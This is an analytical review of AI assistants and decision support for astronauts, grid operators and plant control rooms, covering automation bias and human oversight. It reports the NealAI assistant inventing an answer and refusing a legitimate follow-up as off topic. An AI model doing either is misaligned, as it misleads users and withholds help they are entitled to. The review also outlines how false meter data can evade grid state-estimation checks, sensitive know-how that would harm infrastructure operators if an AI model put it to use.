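In *NealAI*, Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues describe an assistant from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the European Space Agency. In July 2025 an astronaut on the space station commanded four robots in a simulated Martian landscape in Germany and could type questions to NealAI about the mission, the robots and the controls. The software first selects the source of information the question needs, such as the mission plan or the current state of a robot. It then retrieves the relevant text and uses a language model to write an answer. Retrieving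 the robot's current state matters because a correct instruction can become wrong within minutes. The humanoid robot, for example, must locate a container before it can pick it up.

The astronaut began with five questions that the team had planned in advance, and NealAI answered them accurately. A few minutes of free questions revealed more:

- It correctly identified the two robots that resemble dogs.
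- It named one of those two as the fastest robot, which was wrong. Asked later about that robot's speed, it replied that it did not have the information.
- It refused the follow-up question "And how fast is that?" because it kept no record of the conversation and took the question to be off topic.
- It looked in the wrong place for help with a display problem and made up an answer.

The astronaut rated NealAI between 3 and 5 on five scales from 0 to 6. One person's ratings are weak evidence of how other astronauts would see it.

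The offline tests are more informative. A member of the team judged 387 answers and found 76% of them correct. The software was right about 86% of the time when it had chosen the correct source of information and 43% of the time when it had not, so source selection is a good place to look for improvements. Knestel and colleagues used a small language model that they could run on their own computers, and they plan to try a larger one. The scores measure this prototype and are weak evidence of what current models could do in the same role.

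AMAIA, from the French space agency CNES, can also control equipment in the habitat. *AI4U, Digital Assistant for Operations* (Baron, Marche and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple program that recognises common requests, such as turning on a light, and handles them in about 0.2 seconds. More complicated requests go to a language model, which takes 5 to 12 seconds. This split makes responses to routine requests faster and more predictable. AMAIA also accepts commands such as turning off a water pump, so a misunderstood request may do more harm than a wrong answer on a screen.

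Six people used AMAIA's text chat during a month-long simulated Mars mission at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, where they could contact the outside only during a limited daily window. They praised it as clear, responsive and easy to use, and the trial exposed faults in speech recognition that the team later fixed. Baron and colleagues had measured response times but had not yet formally tested accuracy. In *Human-AI Interaction in Space*, Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu (2025) had seven people rate another assistant, Harmony, both in an ordinary setting and at the same station. Comparing those ratings can show how isolation changes people's opinion of an assistant, but not whether the assistant helps them.

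### Tools for ground controllers

Ground controllers will still have work to do when crews handle urgent faults themselves, but they will see less of what the crew is doing. On the station, one program shows the schedule and another shows the procedures, with only links from one to the other. To tell whether an astronaut is running late, controllers have to follow the video and voice channels, but a distant spacecraft may not have the bandwidth for live video.

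In *Integrating Mission Timelines and Procedures to Enhance Situational Awareness* (2022), Karasinski, Zheng and colleagues built a mock-up of Playbook that combined timelines with procedures. It tracked each step of a procedure, estimated whether the task would finish on time and displayed readings from the equipment. A message that step 6 is complete needs far less bandwidth than video of someone completing it.

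Nine people, some with experience of station operations, tried the mock-up in sessions of about 45 minutes. They played a controller following an astronaut's maintenance task and thought aloud as they worked. All of them found the extra information helpful, but they interpreted it differently. For example, a green light on a hatch could mean that the hatch was closed or that it was in the right position for the task, and a controller who guessed wrong might believe that a step was complete when it was not. Karasinski and colleagues recommend showing the required state beside the actual state. The study was well suited to finding such problems, but it did not compare the mock-up with existing tools, so the participants' approval is not evidence that their awareness improved.

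The week-long sessions of Hallmark, the space command programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, also served mainly to find faults. Because the software kept changing, results could have improved between sessions either because the software was better or because operators had learned to use it. The single-feature tests that Hallmark's evaluators designed for the last phase were a better way to measure whether a feature helped.

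## Decision support in power-grid and process-plant control rooms

Control-room operators do not face the communication delays of a distant space crew, but their workload varies widely. They may have little to do for a whole shift, and then one fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes.

### Quiet shifts and alarm floods

*ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) describes a simplified version of a plant operator's job. An operator watches eleven readings from a simulated plant that reacts ethene with water. When a reading leaves its normal range, a beep sounds and its label turns from black to red. The operator finds the reading on the alarm list, opens a graph of its recent values, works out the cause, moves a valve slightly and waits to see the effect. If the disturbance lasts more than two minutes,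 the plant shuts itself down.

Real plants have far more readings, and one fault can disturb many of them. If a cooling pump stops, flow falls, then temperatures rise, then pressures rise, and each change sets off its own alarm. Suppose ten alarms arrive a minute apart and each takes the operator two minutes to deal with. An operator who takes them in order will have dealt with five after ten minutes, and the last alarm, which may be the most urgent, will wait nine minutes for attention.

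Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Managing the unexpected* that automation can leave operators with little to do for long stretches, so they may have lost track of what the plant is doing when the automation fails and they have to take over.

Grid operators use some of their quiet time to prepare for failures through contingency analysis, in which software calculates what would happen if any single line, transformer or generator failed now. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which losing one line would cut the voltage at a substation to 80% of normal. The operating manual gives the operator 15 minutes to correct this. The operator first looks for nearby equipment that could raise the voltage, finds none, and asks the nearest power station to start a generator.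 If the voltage would still be too low, the operator plans to cut off some customers, checks in a simulator that the plan would cause no new problem elsewhere, and then carries it out.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. and gave the operators no sign that it had stopped. Three major power lines then failed, at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41, without triggering an alarm. Other companies telephoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators gave the calls too little weight because their own screens showed nothing wrong. At about 3:42 they recognised that their computers had a serious fault. A fourth major line failed at 4:05, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people. The official inquiry concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron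 before the fourth line failed could have prevented the blackout.

An alarm system that fails silently can be worse than none, because operators take silence as evidence that nothing has failed. For illustration, suppose callers who report a failed line are right 90% of the time, and a working alarm system catches 99% of failures and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 calls, 900 are correct and 100 are mistaken. A working system stays silent for 9 of the correct calls and all 100 mistaken ones. If the alarms are silent when a call comes in, the chance that the line has failed is therefore 9 in 109, or about 8%, so the operator is right to doubt the caller.

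If the alarm system has stopped working, it is silent for all 1,000 calls, and 900 of them are correct. An operator with no alarm system would believe the callers and be right 90% of the time. An operator who still trusts the failed system would doubt the callers because no alarm had sounded, and would be wrong 90% of the time, even though the same rule worked well the day before.

As a simple safeguard, the alarm software can send a test message every minute, and a separate device can warn the operator if the message does not arrive. The warning has to reach the operator, not only computer staff. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers that afternoon but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again.

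The regional organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy could not make up for the failure. Its own software for estimating the state of the grid was out of use for much of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on.

### When the readings may be false

A test message can confirm that software is running, but not that its readings are correct. Grid software normally catches a faulty meter by comparing its reading with those of other meters. Suppose two lines bring 60 and 40 megawatts into a substation that supplies 100. If the first line's meter wrongly reads 80, the measured input exceeds the output by 20 megawatts, and the software can reject the reading. An attacker who controls both line meters and the output meter could make them read 80, 40 and 120, and the check would miss the error because the input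 and output still match.

Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows a grid's layout and can alter enough of its meters can make the control-room software report a false state without raising a warning. In a simplified model, the meter readings *z* depend on the state of the grid *x* through the equation *z* = *Hx*, where *H* describes the layout. The software finds the state that best fits the readings and raises a warning if the fit is poor. If the attacker wants to shift the reported state by *c*, they add *Hc* to the readings, which become *Hx* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*). The altered readings fit the state *x* + *c* as well as the original readings fit *x*, so the check doesn't detect the change.

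The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, attacked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and played recorded normal readings back to the control system, so operators saw false readings.

Decision support makes this problem worse if it draws on the same data, because it will give plausible advice about a situation that does not exist. A second gauge may not help, because an attacker inside the network can change both readings. The operator needs evidence from a separate source, such as a worker reading a gauge on the equipment. The telephone calls in 2003 were evidence of this kind.

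Independent checks take time, and most strange readings come from ordinary faults. An operator who doubted every screen would respond too slowly during an alarm flood. As with confirmation prompts, it makes sense to reserve them for actions that are hard to reverse, and to have the software list the readings behind each recommendation so the operator knows which to check.

### The formaldehyde-plant experiment

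Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested AI advice in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 47 participants were students with limited knowledge of chemical engineering and control rooms. Both groups had procedures on a screen, and one group also had a box of AI suggestions. (Abbas and colleagues put 23 people in one group and 25 in the other, which makes 48.)

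Everyone worked through three scenarios lasting 15 to 18 minutes each:

- In the first, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen normally fills the space as a pump removes methanol, so the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. If the pressure falls too far, air can enter and form a flammable mixture.
- In the second, the main nitrogen supply fails. The operator switches to a backup that starts slowly, and reduces the pump's power in the meantime.
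- In the third, a cooling fault sets off an alarm flood. The control room cannot repair it, so the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating while a field worker does.

The software's first layer is an influence diagram, a network that links possible faults, readings, actions and outcomes by probabilities. It estimates how likely each fault is, then scores each action by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the pressure control has failed and a 20% chance that only the sensor has. Switching to manual control is worth 100 in the first case and 40 in the second, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Waiting is worth 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, so its expected utility is 20. The software would recommend manual control and show the relevant step of the procedure.

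The diagram can give a setting only as a range, so the second layer finds an exact figure using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Here the reward falls as the plant's readings move away from their targets. If two readings are 2 and 3 units off, the reward is −5.

The reasoning behind the learned figure is hard to inspect, so the software shows the figure only if it falls within the diagram's range. For example, if the diagram gives a nitrogen flow of 4 to 5 units and the learning program proposes 4.6, the operator sees 4.6. If the program proposes 6.2, the operator sees the procedure and the diagram's range instead.

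This check catches a learned setting that is far from what the experts who built the diagram would expect, but it cannot catch an error in the diagram itself. If the diagram has identified the wrong fault and the correct flow is 6.2, the software will hide that figure and show a wrong range. Abbas and colleagues do not report how often the check withheld a figure.

The main differences between the groups were as follows:

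| Measure | Group with AI suggestions, compared with the other group |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover | Shorter |
| Alarms, and plant displays opened | Fewer |
| Recovery and final state of the plant | About the same |
| Self-rated workload | Lower |
| Self-rated situation awareness | Lower |
| Pulse | Lower |
| Skin conductance and temperature | Higher |

People worked faster with the suggestions and found the work easier, but the plant ended up in about the same state as without them. With groups this small, a moderate difference in outcomes could easily go undetected. Abbas and colleagues found that during the alarm flood, people with the AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the exact settings.

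The paper contradicts itself on two important points. The abstract and conclusion report higher situation awareness with the AI, but the results and discussion report lower awareness. In the results, the group without AI performed better overall, while the discussion reports that the group with AI did. The detailed results are safer to rely on, but the paper includes no significance tests for them, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

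The awareness finding is weak evidence either way. Both measures, SART and a version of SPAM, were questionnaires, and Abbas and colleagues print a nonstandard formula for SART. The eye-tracking data are consistent with a loss of awareness, because people with the AI looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures. They may have learned less about the plant as a result, but nobody tested what they knew.

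Abbas and colleagues also propose a third layer, which would predict from the plant's logs and the operator's actions whether the operator is about to fail. It could then take over part of the recovery if the operator agrees. Their model identified failures in the alarm flood with 95.8% accuracy on the recorded data, but they have not yet tested it on people during a task.

### Alarm ranking, screen procedures and AI

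Amazu, Mietkiewicz, Maria Chiara Leva and others analysed a larger version of the experiment, with four groups of 23 people. Most participants were chemical engineering students, and the final analysis included 87 of the 92. This version appears to include the two groups above, so it is a fuller account of the same evidence rather than an independent repeat.

Each group had one more form of support than the one before. The first had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second also had alarm rationalisation (choosing which alarms deserve the operator's attention and ranking them). The third had its procedures on a screen instead of on paper, and the fourth also had the AI. The table shows the main significant differences each addition made.

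| Addition | Simple fault | Moderate fault | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rationalisation | Fewer alarms | None | Fewer failures, but less accurate settings |
| Procedures on a screen | Faster response | Fewer poor results, but also fewer excellent ones | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI suggestions | Fewer alarms, faster reaction and recovery | Fewer alarms, faster recovery, more accurate settings and safer outcomes | More alarms acknowledged |

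The AI clearly helped with the two easier faults. It detected them early and gave instructions for responding, often before an alarm sounded. In the alarm flood, when people needed help most, the only significant difference it made was to the number of alarms they acknowledged.

The AI also did not significantly reduce the failure rate in any scenario. Almost everyone succeeded with the simple fault anyway, so there was little room for improvement there. Speed may also matter less than it seems, because Amazu and colleagues found that reaction time did not help predict failure. The number of alarms and the scenario's difficulty were much better predictors.

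Alarm rationalisation was the only addition that significantly reduced failures, and only in the flood. This result is promising but uncertain, because Amazu and colleagues ran 96 tests across the three comparisons, and about five would have come out significant even if none of the support had any effect. The reduction in failures had a p-value of 0.034 and could well be one of those five. Many of the AI's effects on speed had p-values below 0.001 and are much less likely to be due to chance.

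Two statistical models estimated each group's probability of success. A Bayesian network and a logistic regression agreed fairly well on the moderate fault but not on the flood:

| Group | Moderate fault: network | Moderate fault: regression | Flood: network | Flood: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
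| Ranked alarms, screen procedures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Ranked alarms, screen procedures, AI | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

For the flood, the network puts ranked alarms with paper first, and the regression puts the AI first. This is probably partly because the regression treats the four groups as points on a single scale, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from the first group to the fourth. The network does not treat the groups this way, so its ranking seems more credible. Even so, the direct comparisons found no significant difference in failures between paper and screen, or between screen and AI.

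A plant manager could reasonably decide to improve the alarms before buying an AI adviser. Improving the alarms costs less and does not add messages during an alarm flood, as an adviser would.

### A recommender for grid operators

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested an early tool called ACAT, which recommends responses to problems that contingency analysis reveals. ACAT compares the grid's present state with known stable states and works out a series of steps to reach one of them. A neural network trained on simulated grids then checks whether those steps would cause new problems.

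Wenskovitch and colleagues tested ACAT with one experienced person in a replica control room. Over three part-days, the operator worked through seven scenarios on a standard model grid, with and without it. The researchers recorded the time taken and two penalty scores, for which lower is better. The action penalty measures how much the operator changed the grid, since moving generation costs money and switching equipment carries risk. The system penalty totals how far parts of the grid remain outside their limits. The table gives the scores for the plans the operator finally carried out. For the scenarios without ACAT, it uses the first attempt.

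| Scenario | Seconds without / with ACAT | Action penalty without / with | System penalty without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Easy: overloaded lines | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium: overload in the south | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Medium: power crossing long lines | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
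| Medium: voltage collapse in the west | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
| Hard: possible blackout | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

The operator was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in two. The zero in the first row represents a case that the operator solved at once from memory. Across all seven scenarios, the action penalties were 26% higher with ACAT.

The operator often ignored ACAT's advice, so these figures do not show that the advice was bad. In the second scenario, the action penalty was 296 both with ACAT and in a repeat without it, so the operator probably used the same plan both times. ACAT's best result was in the fourth scenario, where the action penalty fell by half, which Wenskovitch and colleagues take as evidence that the tool helped. But the operator had already solved that problem once without ACAT, and in another attempt without it took 150 seconds and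 scored 285, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

The workload results also disagree. Heart-rate measures indicated a heavier load with ACAT in three scenarios, while the operator's questionnaire ratings hardly changed overall.

The operator's comments were more useful than the scores. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so the operator had to translate each recommendation. It too often proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort. The operator solved every scenario without doing so. ACAT also never suggested some ordinary remedies, such as switching lines or starting idle power stations. The operator said understanding the advice took longer than solving the problem without it.

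Like other small trials, this one was useful for finding faults, but it tested only one operator, so it cannot show whether a corrected version would help grid operators in general.

### Nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators follow written procedures for most faults, so much of the support in their control rooms helps them choose or carry out the right procedure. Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which 32 graduate students with backgrounds like those of new operators passed a qualification test, then used software that identified the procedure for an abnormal event. The software reduced errors and decision time by 25% each, and the students reported less mental workload. Errors fell here but not in the formaldehyde experiment, possibly because this software helped with a single well-defined choice.

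More recent work focuses on carrying out the procedure. Computer-based procedures can check a step against the plant's readings, but Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoGraph* that these procedures often lack a link between the words of a step and the buttons on the screen. An instruction to return a system to normal may require several actions on different displays, and an operator can miss one.

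AutoGraph records where operators click and builds a map of the controls from those clicks. It then matches each step of a procedure to a path through the map. A path with several stages marks a step that deserves extra care, and the software can also click through the path for the operator. Xiao and colleagues tested it on a full simulator of a Chinese nuclear plant, where six graduate students worked through five tasks made up of 29 smaller steps. They report that automation significantly reduced task time.

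The experiment is a reasonable test of whether the software can find and press the right buttons, but weaker evidence about safety. The students competed for a reward for the fastest time, meant to create pressure and provoke mistakes, whereas real operators have no such incentive to rush. Clicking faster also doesn't help an operator who has chosen the wrong procedure, and it may leave less time to notice the mistake.

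Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ATIM*, address an earlier stage of design with a model that predicts how long an operator will need for an action. The prediction is based on features of the display, such as the number of items on the screen, how similar their names are and how far the cursor has to travel. A designer could compare the prediction with the time the plant allows and redesign a display that leaves too little margin. The model has separate settings for students and experienced operators.

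On held-out data, the model's predictions were off by 3.17 seconds on average and had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual times, so they accounted for about 44% of the variation (0.66 squared). A three-second error hardly matters when an operator has ten minutes, but such errors could add up over a procedure with many steps. The tasks involved reading and checking values, so the model does not yet cover the time an operator needs to work out what has gone wrong.

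### Commercial assistants

Companies already sell AI assistants for control rooms. In March 2026, Honeywell launched the Experion Operations Assistant after piloting it with the oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies (Honeywell, 2026). The software combines a plant's past data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it predicted problems an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would normally have occurred.

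This is the company's claim. An extra 5 minutes would be valuable in a plant like the one Balaji and colleagues simulated, where the operator has only two minutes. But an average lead time counts only successful predictions, so it does not show how many events the software missed or how many of its warnings were false.

False warnings could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a unit has 10 events a month and the software predicts 9 of them, but also gives one false warning per eight-hour shift. Over 30 days, operators would receive 90 false warnings and 9 real ones, so only one warning in eleven would be worth acting on. The software's average lead time would be the same if it gave no false warnings.

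In an earlier announcement, Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events at a coking unit in TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. Five events are too few for a reliable average. It is also hard to know whether a forecast was correct if the operator acted on it and no alarm followed, since the alarm might not have sounded anyway. Honeywell could avoid this problem by hiding the software's forecasts from operators for several months and comparing the forecasts with the alarms that occurred.

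Sales are outpacing published testing. SME Channels' *Honeywell Unveils AI-Powered Experion Cognition* describes a larger product that includes the assistant, and repeats the figure of 5 to 10 minutes. In October 2026 Honeywell announced plans for an AI platform at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria, mainly to help engineers find production bottlenecks and investigate faults. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* gives the company's preliminary estimate of more than $60 million a year in gross benefits. That estimate is a forecast about production and does not measure operators' errors.

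The formaldehyde experiment is the closest independent evidence because its software also warned people before an alarm sounded. It supports part of Honeywell's case, since early advice led to fewer alarms and faster recovery from the easier faults. It does not support expecting the same benefit in an alarm flood, and its participants were students using different software from Honeywell's.

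## When operators follow, ignore or check the advice

Operators who get ten false warnings for every real one may start to ignore them all, and they may stop checking software that has been right for months. Either habit can undo the benefit of good software, so testing the software without operators cannot show how much it will help.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is the operator's expectation that a tool will help, and reliance is how far the operator acts on what the tool recommends or reports. Researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, by asking people, and reliance, which is behaviour, by watching them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking. An operator who checks the tool's diagnosis against a second gauge before accepting it is relying on the tool but is not showing automation bias.

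People can rely on a tool they distrust. A grid operator may doubt a recommender but still follow it during an alarm flood because there is no time to work out an alternative. Another operator may trust the same tool but ignore it because they have already solved the problem. However, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) finds inconsistent evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

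The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if they had a favourable attitude to AI or if the correction took extra work. Warning operators not to trust the tool would not reduce that work.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors caused by automation bias. Operators make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission in 2003 when they took the absence of alarms to mean that no line had failed.

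Operators can also underuse a good tool, often because of false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi cite research in which the software's early mistakes made people sceptical of its later advice. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) mentions a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual control unless managers were present.

One theory is that people follow a tool when they trust it more than they trust themselves. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) tested this with 80 students, who sorted products as intact or faulty by judging the lengths of bars on a screen. Half had an aid that was right 90% of the time, and the other half had one that was right 70%. The researchers set the difficulty so that people working alone would be right about 80% of the time.

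The students followed the better aid less than they should have, but they also used the worse one. Those who trusted their aid more relied on it more, as the theory predicts, but self-confidence made no difference. Telling students after each decision whether they had been right increased their use of the better aid without reducing their use of the worse one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate and shared the decisions with it, without working out whether they or the aid were better at the task.

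### How a better tool can give a worse result

Advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows invented figures for 1,000 recommendations from an older tool that is right 90% of the time and a newer one that is right 95% of the time. In this example, operators who reject wrong advice find the correct action, and those who reject right advice do not.

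| Outcome | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, followed | 882 | 950 |
| Right advice, rejected | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong advice, followed | 20 | 45 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 80 | 5 |
| Correct actions in total | 962 | 955 |

The operator checks everything the older tool recommends and catches 80 of its 100 errors. The newer tool is wrong so rarely that the operator has almost stopped checking, and catches only 5 of its 50 errors. The number of correct actions falls slightly, from 962 to 955, but the operator follows more than twice as much wrong advice. If following wrong advice can kill someone and rejecting right advice only causes a delay, the newer tool is much worse.

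The newer tool makes half as many errors, so an operator who still caught 80% of them would follow only 10 wrong recommendations. If the catch rate fell to 60%, the operator would follow 20 (50 × 0.4 = 20), as many as with the older tool, and any further drop would let more through. Developers therefore need to know how improving the software changes the catch rate, which they can learn only by testing it with operators.

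### The out-of-the-loop problem

Operators who have left a task to automation often struggle to take over when the automation fails. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) give several possible reasons in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Operators may lose their skills, stop watching closely or get less feedback from the process. They may also passively read the software's conclusions instead of working out their own.

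Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system and then made the system fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. The loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. That explanation also fits the loss of awareness with PATH's automated routes.

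An operator who must approve every action is still out of the loop in this sense if they approve them all without following what the process is doing.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Her paper is about industrial plants, where operators monitor automatic controls and take over when something goes wrong. The argument rests on four premises, each of which has at least a partial reply:

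- Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest. Some of the remaining tasks may be easy, but they include faults that nobody foresaw. Better software can handle more of these, though the faults that still reach the operator will then be rarer and less familiar.
- Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Simulators and regular periods of manual control can help, and Bainbridge recommends them. But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training also has to teach general strategies.
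- Operators need time to form a picture of the process. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An automatic shutdown makes a sudden takeover unnecessary where stopping is safe and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to keep going. For faults that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wants a reliable automatic response. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, she would not build the process at all.
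- People are bad at watching for rare failures. Experiments show that even motivated people cannot keep their attention on an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can do the watching, but somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic controls can also compensate for a growing fault until they reach their limit, which hides it from the operator. Bainbridge therefore wants automation to fail in an obvious way.

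If Bainbridge's premises hold, an operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

The argument is weaker for decision support, because the operator still makes the decisions and so gets some practice. Bainbridge replies that people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the steps themselves, and do not practise thinking the problem through. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had the extra work of checking the computer. The grid operator who tested ACAT had a similar complaint.

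*Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply, and adds that people struggle to understand AI and see its limits. All four premises are plausible, but experiments are needed to establish how much performance operators lose and how much of it training can restore.

### What happens as automation increases

The lumberjack effect, so named because taller trees fall harder, is the idea that more automation helps until it fails, and then does more harm. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea using their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, where a higher degree means the software does more within a stage of the work or takes on later stages.

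The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
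| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in normal performance is the clearest of these results. The effects on workload and awareness are weaker, and experiments produced conflicting results for both. Li, Wickens and colleagues seem to have found one of the sharpest trade-offs when they had people control a simulated robotic arm, a task that space station crews also perform. More automation improved the participants' performance and reduced their workload, but also reduced their awareness.

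The trade-off seemed strongest when software went from interpreting information to choosing an action. This change had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure, but the figure appears to rest on only two experiments. It is therefore a promising but unproven reason to let software interpret the data and leave the choice to the operator, as Marvin does.

Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) looked for the effect among professional operators in a full nuclear control-room simulator, using a computer-based procedure system with different degrees of automation. The operators handled plant faults no worse with more automation, and one measure of their awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

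Wickens and colleagues object that the fault was in a plant valve, while the procedure software kept working. Working software should help operators deal with a broken valve, so the experiment did not test what happens when the software itself fails. The awareness questions covered which readings were important rather than what their current values were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the operators' own ratings did suggest they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

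The objection about the valve is convincing, but the study is still useful evidence that more automated procedures do not necessarily make professional crews worse at handling plant faults. Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so laboratory results may not apply to them. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real control rooms. To settle it, researchers would have to give professional crews software that fails without warning.

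### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

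The result depended on which of the two was better. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One study they discuss used the same design for three tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
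| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. People who could barely spot a fake review had little basis for overruling the software, and overruling it made the results less accurate. An astronaut who takes over a specialist's job could have the same problem.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked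 only 30 papers at each step, so some entries may be wrong.

If the law or common sense requires a person to decide, that person needs to do better with the software than alone, and on average people do. If full automation is an option, the person and software together also need to do better than the software alone. The average results of these comparisons are not a direct guide to safety, because most of the experiments did not involve a running process.

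### Explanations and shown confidence

Explanations should help operators spot bad advice, but they can also make it more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases and reduced it when checking the software's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. "The second gauge is falling too" is a useful explanation of a leak diagnosis because an operator can check it at a glance. An operator might need longer to check a page of reasoning about gas flow than to find the leak alone.

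The pooled evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. This is a correlation across different studies, so the tools that gave explanations may have been better in other ways. Dutta and colleagues' experiment with Daphne doesn't isolate the effect of explanations either, because the more detailed version of Daphne added both reasons and numerical likelihoods.

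A displayed confidence level helps only if it separates good advice from bad. If software reports 90% confidence in every recommendation and is right 90% of the time, the number is accurate on average, but the operator can't use it to decide which recommendations to check. Software that reported 99% for most recommendations and 50% for the few that deserved a closer look would be more useful, provided those figures were accurate too.

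### Judging first

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the software's. The best-documented experiments on this used a justice task, so they are only indirect evidence about operators. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to read witness statements and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system also rated each defendant, but the researchers had set its ratings in advance.

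In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. Seeing the AI's wrong rating first made people less accurate. Only 37% of those who judged the case after seeing the rating were correct, compared with 66% of those who judged it before.

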